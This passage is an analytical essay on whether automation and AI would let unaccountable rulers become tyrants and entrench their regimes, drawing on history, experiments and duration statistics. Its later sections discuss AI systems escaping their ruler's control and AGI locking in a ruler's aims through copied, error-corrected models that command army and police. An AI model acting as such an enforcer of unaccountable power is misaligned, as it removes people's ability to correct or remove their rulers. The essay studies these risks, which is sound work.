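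A ruler who misjudged the reliability of his AI systems could also lose everything at once. But that danger would not make him more careful about his subjects, and errors that harmed only them might last longer. Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao would knowingly have let millions starve, partly because peasants were the party's base and famines had helped bring down several Chinese dynasties. If they are right, his need for the peasants gave him a reason to change course once he knew. A ruler who needed neither his subjects' work nor their support would have less reason to find out whether they were starving.

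## Whether a ruler freed from constraint would choose tyranny

A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation and feared neither rivals nor foreign armies could still treat his subjects well. In Plato's *The Republic*, the character Glaucon argues that nobody would. He tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, gets himself sent to the royal court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring, because nobody has "such an iron nature" that he would leave alone what he could safely take.

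In Plato's Republic, Glaucon argues that anyone with a ring of invisibility would act unjustly. He doesn't believe the case himself, but makes it as strongly as he can so that Socrates will refute it. Socrates concludes that justice is best for the soul, so a man should act justly whether or not he has the ring. But this is a claim about what is good for people, and Glaucon was predicting what they would do. People often do things that are bad for them, so even if Socrates is right, people with the ring might still act unjustly.

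The ring also hid what the shepherd did, so he could rob people and keep his good name. A ruler with an army of robots would not have that protection, because everyone would know who had sent them. If he cared what people thought of him, or what historians would write, he would still have a reason to behave well.

There are three common explanations of why rulers with unchecked power so often abuse it. Cruel people may be more likely to seek power, power may make decent people cruel, or rulers of any character may mistreat their subjects when they gain from it and nobody can stop them. The effect of automation would depend on the explanation. If rulers are cruel mainly because they gain from it, automation that removed the gain might lead to kinder rule. If cruel people are the ones who get power, automation would mostly increase the harm they could do.

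### One king in two countries

Leopold II was the constitutional king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, as his personal property. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) compares how he ruled the two countries. Since one man ruled both at the same time, his character alone can't explain why he ruled them differently.

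In Belgium, Leopold twice removed governments whose policies he disliked, but he had to work with an elected parliament. He supported several reforms that were progressive for their time, including public works to relieve unemployment and an 1889 law that banned the employment of children under twelve. He openly regretted that the constitution limited his power.

In the Congo, Leopold could do as he liked. In 1891 his government claimed the forests where wild rubber grew and made Africans gather the rubber as a tax. Roes (2010) describes how this worked in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*. In one company's territory, each man owed four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the villages and flogged, imprisoned or shot people who fell behind. Soldiers cut off the hands of people they had killed, to prove the killings to their officers.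 Agents who delivered more rubber earned bonuses.

Some historians estimate that about half the population died, perhaps ten million people. Others think the records are too poor to support any such figure. Roes agrees that nobody can give a firm number, but finds abundant evidence that the population collapsed in many places and that forced labour made hunger and disease worse.

Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast by arguing that Leopold needed broad support in Belgium, but in the Congo he needed only the armed men he paid. But a hereditary king does not have to win votes. His ministers did, so the Belgian reforms may be better evidence about them than about him. Either way, he behaved much better in the country where other people could stop him.

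Racism is an obvious rival explanation for Leopold's brutality in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita tests it by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country for 32 years from 1965. Mobutu was Congolese, yet he too relied on a small group, stole on a vast scale and left his people poorer than the African average. So a ruler can plunder a country without being racist. But by Bueno de Mesquita's figures, Mobutu killed hundreds of thousands of people and Leopold killed millions, and racism may account for part of the gap. Roes describes how colonial officials and judges tolerated violence against Africans that they would not have accepted in Europe.

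The profit motive explains more, because similar atrocities happened where Leopold had no power. The French Congo adopted a version of his system. Roger Casement, the British consul whose report helped expose the atrocities in Leopold's Congo, later reported similar ones in rubber gathering in the Amazon.

Leopold never set foot in the Congo, and distance may have made his orders easier to give, as it made shocks easier to give for Milgram's volunteers. Distance also weakened his control. Roes thinks a poor and thinly staffed government pressed its agents for revenue and left them to decide how to get it, so they improvised much of the violence.

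If Leopold's unaccountable power had been the main cause of the violence, the violence would probably have fallen sharply after the Belgian state took over the Congo in 1908. The new government changed the law and gradually replaced forced labour with taxes in coin, but Roes finds little evidence that practice changed abruptly. Van Oost and Henriet, in *After Red Rubber*, quote the campaigner E. D. Morel, who saw "no change whatsoever" when Belgium took over. This is only weak evidence against Bueno de Mesquita's view, because the Belgian parliament answered to Belgian voters, and no Congolese could vote.

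Leopold's agents maimed people to make others work. If machines had gathered the rubber, he would have had no such motive, and no underpaid soldiers trying to earn a bonus. He might have left the villagers alone, or he might have driven them off the land. The Congo is good evidence of what an unaccountable ruler will do for profit, but not of what he will do when cruelty is unprofitable.

### Experiments with power

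It is hard to tell from observing rulers whether power changes people, because those who gain power may have been different to begin with. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by randomly assigning power to students at a Swiss business school.

In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students became leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers, who had no say. With one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders could also gain 150 by taking 180, which left the follower with 10. Some leaders had three followers instead of one.

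The researchers counted the last two options as antisocial, since they enriched the leader by less than they cost the followers. The estimated chance that a leader would choose one of them doubled between the least and the most powerful group:

| Followers | Options | Chance of an antisocial choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted fifteen rounds. Before it began, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and told the leaders that only about 3% had chosen the antisocial option. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds those leaders also got the very lucrative fourth option.

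Most of the leaders with extra power broke the standard they had set themselves. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 19% of those with extra power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those without. With extra power, 52% chose it at least half the time, compared with 20% without. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

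These results do not show that power changed anyone's character, because the fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. Leaders may have had the same values and faced a larger temptation. In the second experiment, behaviour changed most clearly when this option appeared. The estimated chance that a leader with extra power would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when followers were added, and then to 39% when the option was added. Adding followers also spread the harm, so an antisocial choice that took 60 points from one follower took only 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were hurting each person less.

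Another experiment tested whether power changes leaders themselves. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test, but made only half of them boss of a group task. Mead et al. (2018) found that being made boss increased narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, in people with high testosterone. This supports the idea that power changes people, but the researchers measured narcissism soon after the promotion, and the effect might fade or grow over a long reign.

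Leaders in Bendahan's experiments earned about $16 on average in the first experiment and $59 in the second. Someone who takes a few extra dollars from a stranger might be horrified by the idea of starving one, so these choices don't show how many people would become tyrants. A ruler would also have far more to gain than a student, so the experiments might understate the temptation. They are more useful as evidence about promises. The students sincerely said what a responsible leader should do, and most of those who got extra power then acted against it. A politician's sincere promise to use automated forces only for good may be just as unreliable.

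The experiments also count against Glaucon's claim that everyone would use the ring. About one in five of the most powerful leaders never took the selfish option, although nobody could identify or punish them. One such person is enough to refute the claim, but a country would be lucky to have one as its ruler.

### Seeking power and giving it up

Rulers are not a random sample of people. Suppose that 5% of people would be cruel if they had unchecked power, and that these people are ten times as likely as others to make a serious bid for it. They would then make up about a third of the bidders (0.5 / 1.45). Someone who uses secretly loyal machines to overthrow a government has also shown that he is willing to break the law and threaten people with force. A ruler who inherits an automated army is more like Bendahan's students, since he may never have wanted power. Juan Carlos of Spain, who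 inherited power from Franco and then helped lead the country to democracy, is an encouraging example.

Voters and generals would find it hard to screen out bad candidates by watching how they behaved as they rose. Bueno de Mesquita argues that autocrats have reason to act like democrats in their first year or two, when rivals can still remove them, and to reveal their real character only afterwards. He says we will never know whether Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first elected prime minister, was a true democrat, because he was removed from power and killed within months. On this view, a leader's good behaviour before automation is weak evidence of what he would do after it.

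Some rulers have given up power when they could probably have kept it. In 1783 George Washington commanded an army whose unpaid officers were talking about defying Congress. He talked them out of it, and at the end of the year he resigned his commission and went home. He later served two terms as president and declined a third. Washington may not have been able to make himself a dictator, since many of his soldiers wanted to go home too, but he did not try, as some other generals in his position have.

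The Roman general Sulla also gave up power, but he had used it brutally. In 82 BC he captured Rome and became dictator. He published lists of his enemies, whom anyone could kill for a reward, and thousands of people died. A few years later he resigned and retired to the country. A ruler may be willing to give up power but not to use it gently, or the reverse.

Rulers who step down can also leave the job to people who would not. If autocrats passed their machines on to successors, those who disliked absolute power would be under-represented among them. Rulers can avoid this by dismantling their power before they leave. Washington's resignation mattered so much because he handed his authority back to Congress instead of to another general.

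### Whether abundance would make rulers generous

The strongest reason for optimism is that automation could make it very cheap for a ruler to provide for his subjects. Suppose machines made a country a thousand times as productive as it is now. The ruler could give all his subjects their present incomes for a thousandth of what the country produced. Even a fairly selfish ruler might do this, since he would only need to care about them slightly more than about the last thousandth of his wealth.

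He would also have less reason to hurt anyone. Leopold's agents terrorised people because he wanted rubber, and Stalin's officials took grain from starving peasants partly to pay for factories. Other rulers have imprisoned and killed people because they feared losing power. A ruler whose machines did all the work and defeated every revolt would have neither motive, so much of the cruelty seen in history might be of no use to him.

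Rulers have not always become more generous as they got richer. The Congo Free State's finances improved markedly after 1895 and showed large surpluses by the turn of the century, but Leopold kept its administration short of money so that he could spend on imperial projects and his own glory. Oman's sultan spent part of his country's oil income on clinics, while Equatorial Guinea's president did little for most of his people with a similar source of wealth. A thousandth of a country's output is a small share, but an ambitious ruler might prefer to spend it on monuments or spacecraft, or on weapons in case another automated state caught up with his.

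Some people also want cruelty for its own sake. They may enjoy humiliating others, or want revenge on people who once opposed them. Wealth does not remove these desires, and a thousandfold increase in output would make them easier to act on, even if it also made kindness easier. Machines would help too, because a ruler who wanted to torture his old enemies would no longer need to find people willing to do it.

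Wealth cannot satisfy every ideology, because a ruler who thinks that some of his subjects are damned or racially inferior does not stop thinking so when he can easily feed them. Between 1609 and 1614 the Spanish crown expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity, mostly under compulsion. Landowners in Valencia protested that they would lose the people who farmed their estates, but the crown went ahead because it regarded the Moriscos as false Christians and a danger to the kingdom. A richer Spain could have borne the loss of their labour more easily, and if machines had done the farming, the landowners would not have had this reason to object.

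Good intentions may not be enough either. Bueno de Mesquita thinks that few autocrats are public-spirited and that most of those who are have poor ideas about how to help. He believes that Mao, for example, genuinely wanted to improve the lives of the poor when he launched the Great Leap Forward.

Bueno de Mesquita also points out that an autocrat can spend what is left after paying his supporters on good works instead of stealing it. His examples are Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping. A ruler who had to pay nobody would have even more freedom to choose, so we should expect rulers who rely on automation to differ from one another more than past autocrats have. Some might treat their subjects better than any existing government does, and others worse than Leopold did.

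### Five rulers in a row

A benign ruler protects his subjects only while he rules and stays benign. Suppose, to be generous, that each ruler has an 80% chance of treating people well throughout his reign. The chance that five rulers in a row will do so is about 33% (0.8^5), so there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one of them will be a tyrant.

This calculation assumes that the rulers' characters are independent. A kind ruler might choose a kind successor, which would improve the odds. If he could also make the machines preserve his aims after his death, his subjects would depend on the character of one ruler instead of five, and their chance of being treated well would stay close to 80%. But the same method would also preserve a cruel ruler's aims.

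The risk of tyranny also depends on whether good rulers give up their power or merely use it well. Suppose that out of every ten rulers, two are tyrants, two are benign and restore accountable government, and six are benign but leave the system as it was. The chance that a tyrant comes to power within five reigns then falls from 67% to about 46%, because a benign ruler has often restored accountable government first. So a ruler could better protect future generations by giving up unaccountable power than by using it kindly.

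The 80% figure is invented, and the true chance could be much lower. But the same reasoning applies to any figure below 100%. Even at 95%, the chance of five good rulers in a row is only 77%. In a democracy, voters can remove a bad leader at the next election, whereas the subjects of an automated ruler would have to wait for him to die and hope that the next one was better.

### The kindly master

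Even if every ruler were benign, some philosophers would say that their subjects were not free. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher and the best-known modern defender of this view, traces it to ancient Rome. He told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought having a master made people unfree, and that their standard example was a slave with a kind and gentle master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a master who has the right to whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to accept.

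Pettit thinks freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, and *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) explains that, for Pettit, this is true even if that person never interferes. A slave whose master lets him do whatever he wants is therefore still dominated.

Washington gave up power over his fellow citizens but kept it over the more than 300 enslaved people who lived on his estate when he died. Ona Judge, his wife's enslaved personal maid, had easier work than the people in his fields. She escaped in 1796 after learning that Martha Washington planned to give her to a newly married granddaughter. Washington tried for years to get her back. Judge offered to return if the Washingtons would promise to free her when they died, but he refused to bargain. She wanted an assurance that did not depend on her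 owners' wishes, which a kind owner could refuse as easily as a cruel one.

People who depend on someone's goodwill also behave differently from people who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) asks readers to imagine being in other people's power, left to "sink or swim, depending on their say-so", with no way to challenge the decision. A subject in this position will probably watch the ruler's moods, praise his projects and keep quiet about his mistakes, even if the ruler has never punished anyone.

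Critics reply that Pettit sets the standard for freedom too high, because almost anyone could suffer arbitrary interference in some circumstances. A democratic majority could strip a minority of its rights, and an army could stage a coup. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is free. These critics suggest that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so someone with a reliably kind master loses much less freedom than someone with a cruel one.

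Pettit can answer that power is arbitrary only if the people subject to it cannot make its holder consider their interests. A democratic majority has to win votes, obey courts and face the minority's objections. These checks may fail, but they give citizens something to appeal to. The subjects of a ruler who didn't need human cooperation would have no such recourse, because they couldn't vote him out and refusing to work for him would have no effect. This seems as clear a case of domination as any, even if the ruler were benevolent.

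Even if we judge the subjects' freedom by the likelihood of tyranny, it is not secure for long. Someone living under a kind ruler may face little risk this year, but his grandchildren will live under rulers nobody has yet chosen. On the 80% figure, each new ruler has a one-in-five chance of being a tyrant.

### Bad treatment or mere subjection

The definition of tyranny given at the start covers subjugation as well as grave harm. If Pettit is right, and subjugation means having a master at all, then every ruler who governed through machines and answered to nobody would be a tyrant, however well he behaved. The constraint-removal argument would then require much weaker assumptions about rulers' motives, since it would be enough that they kept their power.

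If tyranny requires grave harm, the argument needs the much stronger premise that rulers who could do as they liked would choose to harm people. The evidence does not support this as a general rule. Leopold abused people for a profit that automation might provide without their labor, and some rulers have used great power well or given it up.

Each definition leaves out something important. Counting every unaccountable ruler as a tyrant puts the sultan who built clinics in the same category as the president who kept the oil money, though the difference matters a great deal to the people they ruled. Requiring harm would mean that a country became a tyranny only when its ruler started abusing people, after they had lost the power to stop him.

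## How long unconstrained rule could last

Modern tyrannies have seldom lasted more than a few decades. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and even the Soviet Communist Party lost power after 74 years, 67 of them after Lenin's death. If rulers no longer needed human cooperation, their regimes would probably last longer, but they could last for the rest of one ruler's life, for several centuries, or indefinitely.

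### The record since 1946

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and those dominated by one man typically lasted eight years, while monarchies and one-party regimes typically lasted more than twenty. Individual rulers lasted about seven years on average before somebody removed them.

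Autocracy usually lasted longer than any one regime. The median unbroken period without democracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. Between 1964 and 1971, for example, Bolivia passed through three regimes without an interval of democracy: the first led by a general allied with civilian groups, the second by a junta of senior officers, and the third by a former colonel who held power personally.

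Dictatorships seem to have become more durable since 2000. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, quoted by Democracy Digest, estimate that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years from 1946 to 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since. They attribute much of this increase to digital surveillance and censorship. Digital autocracies have also outlasted their "less technologically savvy peers", according to a passage quoted by CNAS (2020), an American think tank.

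Part of this change may have nothing to do with technology. In 1965 many countries had been independent for less than ten years, so their dictatorships could not have been old. Rich and well-organised regimes can also afford more surveillance, and would probably outlast other regimes even without it.

The rate at which regimes fall seems to have changed less. In the data from Geddes and colleagues, 280 regimes ruled for a combined 4,587 years, and about 226 had ended by 2010, so nearly 5% fell each year. Between 2000 and 2017, 44 autocracies fell, or roughly 4% a year if about sixty were in power in a typical year. This rough check suggests that autocracies have become somewhat harder to bring down, but not twice as hard. Nineteen of the 44 lost power through elections, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. A ruler with an automated army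 could cancel or ignore an election.

Some individual rulers have lasted far longer than seven years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Africa's 'Leaders for Life'* counts fourteen heads of state in sub-Saharan Africa who have held office for more than thirty years since 1960. Freedom House (2026) reports that presidents in six countries cleared the way in 2025 to stay beyond their term limits.

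Paul Biya, who is 93, has ruled Cameroon since 1982. His latest term would end when he is 99, but he looks more vulnerable than ever, according to allAfrica's *Autocracies in Transition*.

### Naming an heir

A ruler who wants his regime to outlive him faces a dilemma. If he names an heir, he creates a rival who would gain from his early death, and ambitious officials will start to court that rival. If he names nobody, his insiders will prepare to fight over his job.

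In 1969 the Chinese Communist Party wrote Lin Biao's name into its constitution as Mao's successor. Mao soon came to distrust him, and in September 1971 Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, after what the party called a plot to kill Mao. In 1995 the crown prince of Qatar took the throne from the emir, who was away in Switzerland. Stalin named no successor, and within four months of his death in March 1953 his colleagues had arrested the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, whom they later shot.

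Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who had overthrown his own father, compromised by naming his successor in a sealed letter, which his family opened after he died in 2020. Because the name was secret, nobody could court or fear the heir while Qaboos was alive.

The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that hereditary succession suits both a ruler and his insiders, who may prefer an undisputed heir to a struggle that any of them might lose. The political scientist Jason Brownlee tested this in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), using data on 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. Insiders accepted a ruler's son where no party had previously chosen a ruler. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from that party.

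Equatorial Guinea may soon provide another test. Teodoro Obiang has ruled for 47 years and has made his son vice president (Mutsaka 2026, *Zimbabwe vote to extend president's term underscores the staying power*).

Automation could make it easier for a ruler to hand power to his son, because fewer insiders would need to accept the son. But it could also make the son more dangerous to his father. The heir to a human army has to win over its generals after his father dies, so he takes a great risk if he kills his father early. That risk would be much smaller for an heir whose credentials would give him command of every machine as soon as his father died.

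### Adding up the risks

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary dictatorship faces these yearly risks of losing power:

- 4% from coups
- 1% from revolts
- 1% from negotiated exits
- 0.5% from foreign removal
- 1.5% from failed successions

Successions happen only occasionally, so the last figure is an average. It would fit a regime in which a ruler died every twenty years and each death had a three in ten chance of ending the regime.

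The risks add up to about 8% a year, so the chance of surviving n years is 0.92ⁿ. That chance falls below one half after about eight years, which is close to the actual median duration of military and personalist regimes.

If automation removed the first three risks completely, the remaining risk would be 2% a year and the median regime would last about 34 years. This assumption favors the constraint-removal argument, since deputies might still fight over the machines. Monarchies have fallen at about the same rate since 1946, so on these figures automation would make a typical dictatorship about as durable as a typical modern monarchy.

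Automation would also add the risk that the ruler loses control of his AI systems to their developer, a thief or the systems themselves. If that risk were 1% a year, the total annual risk would rise to 3% and the median length of rule would fall to about 23 years.

| Total yearly risk | Median duration | Chance of lasting 40 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
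| 8%, without automation | 8 years | 4% | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 2%, with three risks removed | 34 years | 45% | 13% | One in 600 million |
| 3%, with the new AI risk | 23 years | 30% | 5% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling of about 0.01%. After automation has removed three of the five risks, the remaining yearly risk is 2%, which is 200 times higher. Even if the only remaining risk were the 1% yearly chance of losing control of the AI, a regime would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years.

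On these figures, ending a ruler's need for cooperation might be enough to keep him in power for life, but not to keep his regime in power for centuries. Small remaining risks matter more the longer a regime has to last.

### Caplan's totalitarian threat

Totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives, have been short-lived. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a book chapter with extracts published on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inherent or a lucky accident. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he thinks that past totalitarian states ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed their control. For example, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

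In a later Econlib post, Caplan argues that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", so the outlook is bleak until the founding generation has died. He also accepts a reader's point that a brutal founder's children will probably be less extreme than the founder.

Caplan argues that to last, a totalitarian state must produce successors as committed as its founder. But as long as free countries exist, it also has to keep up with them, which means letting some of its future leaders see how people live there, and this may destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards a world government, which would leave no free countries for comparison.

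Mikhail Gorbachev fits this account fairly well. He travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he became the Soviet leader, and later compared his own country unfavourably with what he had seen. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he has ruled North Korea much as his father did. Seeing a free country may weaken an heir's faith in his regime, but he can still refuse to share power for fear of losing it and his life.

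Automation could weaken Caplan's dilemma even without a world government. If AI systems did a country's research and ran its industry, the country might keep up with its rivals without sending anyone abroad. Its ruler could then raise his heirs in isolation.

### How likely Caplan thinks it is

Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, meaning a regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever, below 1%. It assumes that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench his rule permanently would succeed only 5% of the time, partly because other people would resist.

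Caplan's estimate covers a thousand years and the 80,000 Hours estimate covers about one century, so his higher figure does not mean he is much more pessimistic. If the danger were spread evenly, his 5% chance would be about 0.5% per century. The two estimates also concern slightly different outcomes, since 80,000 Hours includes regimes that dominate only a large part of the world. Both are guesses, and their rough agreement is weak evidence because 80,000 Hours had read Caplan.

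### Copying a ruler's aims

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how a ruler could do without human successors. If he had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people can, he could train it to pursue his aims and give it control of his army and police. It would continue to pursue those aims after he died.

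Rulers have always tried to pass on their aims through people, who have to teach their replacements before they die. Each generation understands its instructions a little differently or has reasons to ignore them. Franco assured Spaniards in 1969 that he had left everything "tied up and well tied", but Juan Carlos, his chosen successor, undid it soon after Franco died.

A computer file can be copied any number of times without changing. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its AI in different places, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year. The regime compares them every year and replaces any copy that differs from the other two. An error survives only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted, and the chance falls to about 0.001%, well below the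 0.01% a year that a thousand-year regime could tolerate.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that an AI system could preserve aims too complicated to write down. The regime could keep a copy of a system with detailed knowledge of the ruler's views, ask it what he would have wanted in a new situation, and then reset it so that answering questions did not gradually change it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it were strong enough to defend itself against every rival.

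Holden Karnofsky helped to popularise the idea that AI could lock a society into one form for billions of years, but he has acknowledged that it is a weak point in his own argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a Cold Takes post, he called his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes he had relied on, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which makes a good case that information could survive for a very long time. However, a regime needs much more than accurate records to survive.

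### Why the risk might not fall so low

Exact copying does not guarantee that a ruler's aims will last. A constitution can keep the same words for two centuries while judges change how they interpret them. A stored copy of the ruler's views could settle some disputes, but only if it was accurate. If the ruler had misunderstood what he was training the AI to do, error correction would preserve the mistake. He might also change his mind every few years, and might not want to bind his successors to the views he held late in life.

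People close to the ruler would have reasons to oppose leaving the country to an AI system. A son who expected to inherit it might act before his father could finish the handover. If the ruler instead divided the machines among his children, they could go to war. Charlemagne's empire passed to one surviving son, but his grandsons fought over it and split it into three in 843. Dividing the machines would also give each heir foreign rivals again, even if the founder had conquered the world.

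Some dangers would be unforeseen. Around 1525, for example, the Inca emperor Huayna Capac had no reason to think that a disease from another continent might kill him. Counting only the dangers we can name would lead to the absurd conclusion that the ruler in the illustration would face no risk, and his regime would last forever, if he also solved succession and had no foreign enemies left.

Risks can also cause one another. Disease probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, and his sons fought a civil war over the succession. The Spanish arrived as the war was ending and captured the winner in 1532. An automated regime might fall in a similar way. A fault that disabled its machines would also bring back the dangers of coups, revolts and invasion while the regime was weak.

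A fault shared by all the copies would also defeat the copying scheme. The calculation for five copies assumes that they fail independently. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a design flaw or attack would corrupt all of them, the chance of avoiding this for a thousand years would be only 37%, however many copies there were.

Defenders of the lock-in idea can reply that past states lacked the means to prepare for disasters. An AI system far more capable than people might anticipate plagues and design flaws that past rulers could not have foreseen, and a regime that ruled the whole world could spend enormous sums on its own safety. This might be true, but nobody could confirm that the yearly risk had fallen to 0.01%. If fifty automated regimes each survived for sixty years, they would have a combined record of 3,000 years without a failure. A record that good would still have a 5%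 chance of occurring if the true risk were 0.1% a year.

The chance that an automated regime lasts for a very long time depends more on our uncertainty about its yearly risk of collapse than on the most likely figure for that risk. Suppose we are 95% sure that the risk is 2% a year and give a 5% chance to 0.01%. The chance that the regime lasts a thousand years is then about 4.5%, almost all of it from the less likely possibility. Someone can therefore expect automated regimes to collapse within decades and still reasonably worry about one that doesn't.

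### A lifetime, centuries or for ever

Ruling for a lifetime requires the least, and many dictators with human armies have managed it. Removing the risk of coups and revolts would make it much more common. A ruler who took power at 45 would need to last about forty years. In the illustration, automation raises his regime's chance of lasting that long from 4% to 45%, or to 30% after accounting for the risk that he loses control of the AI. He might also try to live longer. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* mentions that Kazakhstan's leader spent millions in public money developing a probiotic yogurt drink for this purpose.

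To last for centuries, a regime would have to survive several successions. To have an even chance of lasting 200 years, it would need a total risk of ending of no more than about 0.35% a year, which is less than the risk of foreign removal alone in the illustration. Very good medicine would not be enough by itself to make a regime last much longer than that. If a ruler stopped ageing but still had a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, he would have only a 37% chance of living another thousand years.

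Tyranny could last for centuries even if no single regime did. If automated regimes fell at a rate of 2% a year and half of them were replaced by another tyranny, about the same share as among autocracies that have fallen since 1946, tyranny would end at a rate of 1% a year and last a median of 69 years. If whoever seized the machines ruled the same way nine times out of ten, the rate would be 0.2% a year and the median about 350 years.

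To last for ever, a regime would have to keep becoming safer, because it will eventually fall if its yearly risk of falling stays constant, however small that risk is. If the risk were 1% a year in the first century and halved in every century after that, the regime would have about a 13% chance of lasting for ever. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar case, in which a regime defeats its last rival and then steadily improves its defences. Besides that victory, the regime would need an accurate copy of somebody's aims, and machines that stayed under control throughout the early centuries, when the danger was greatest.
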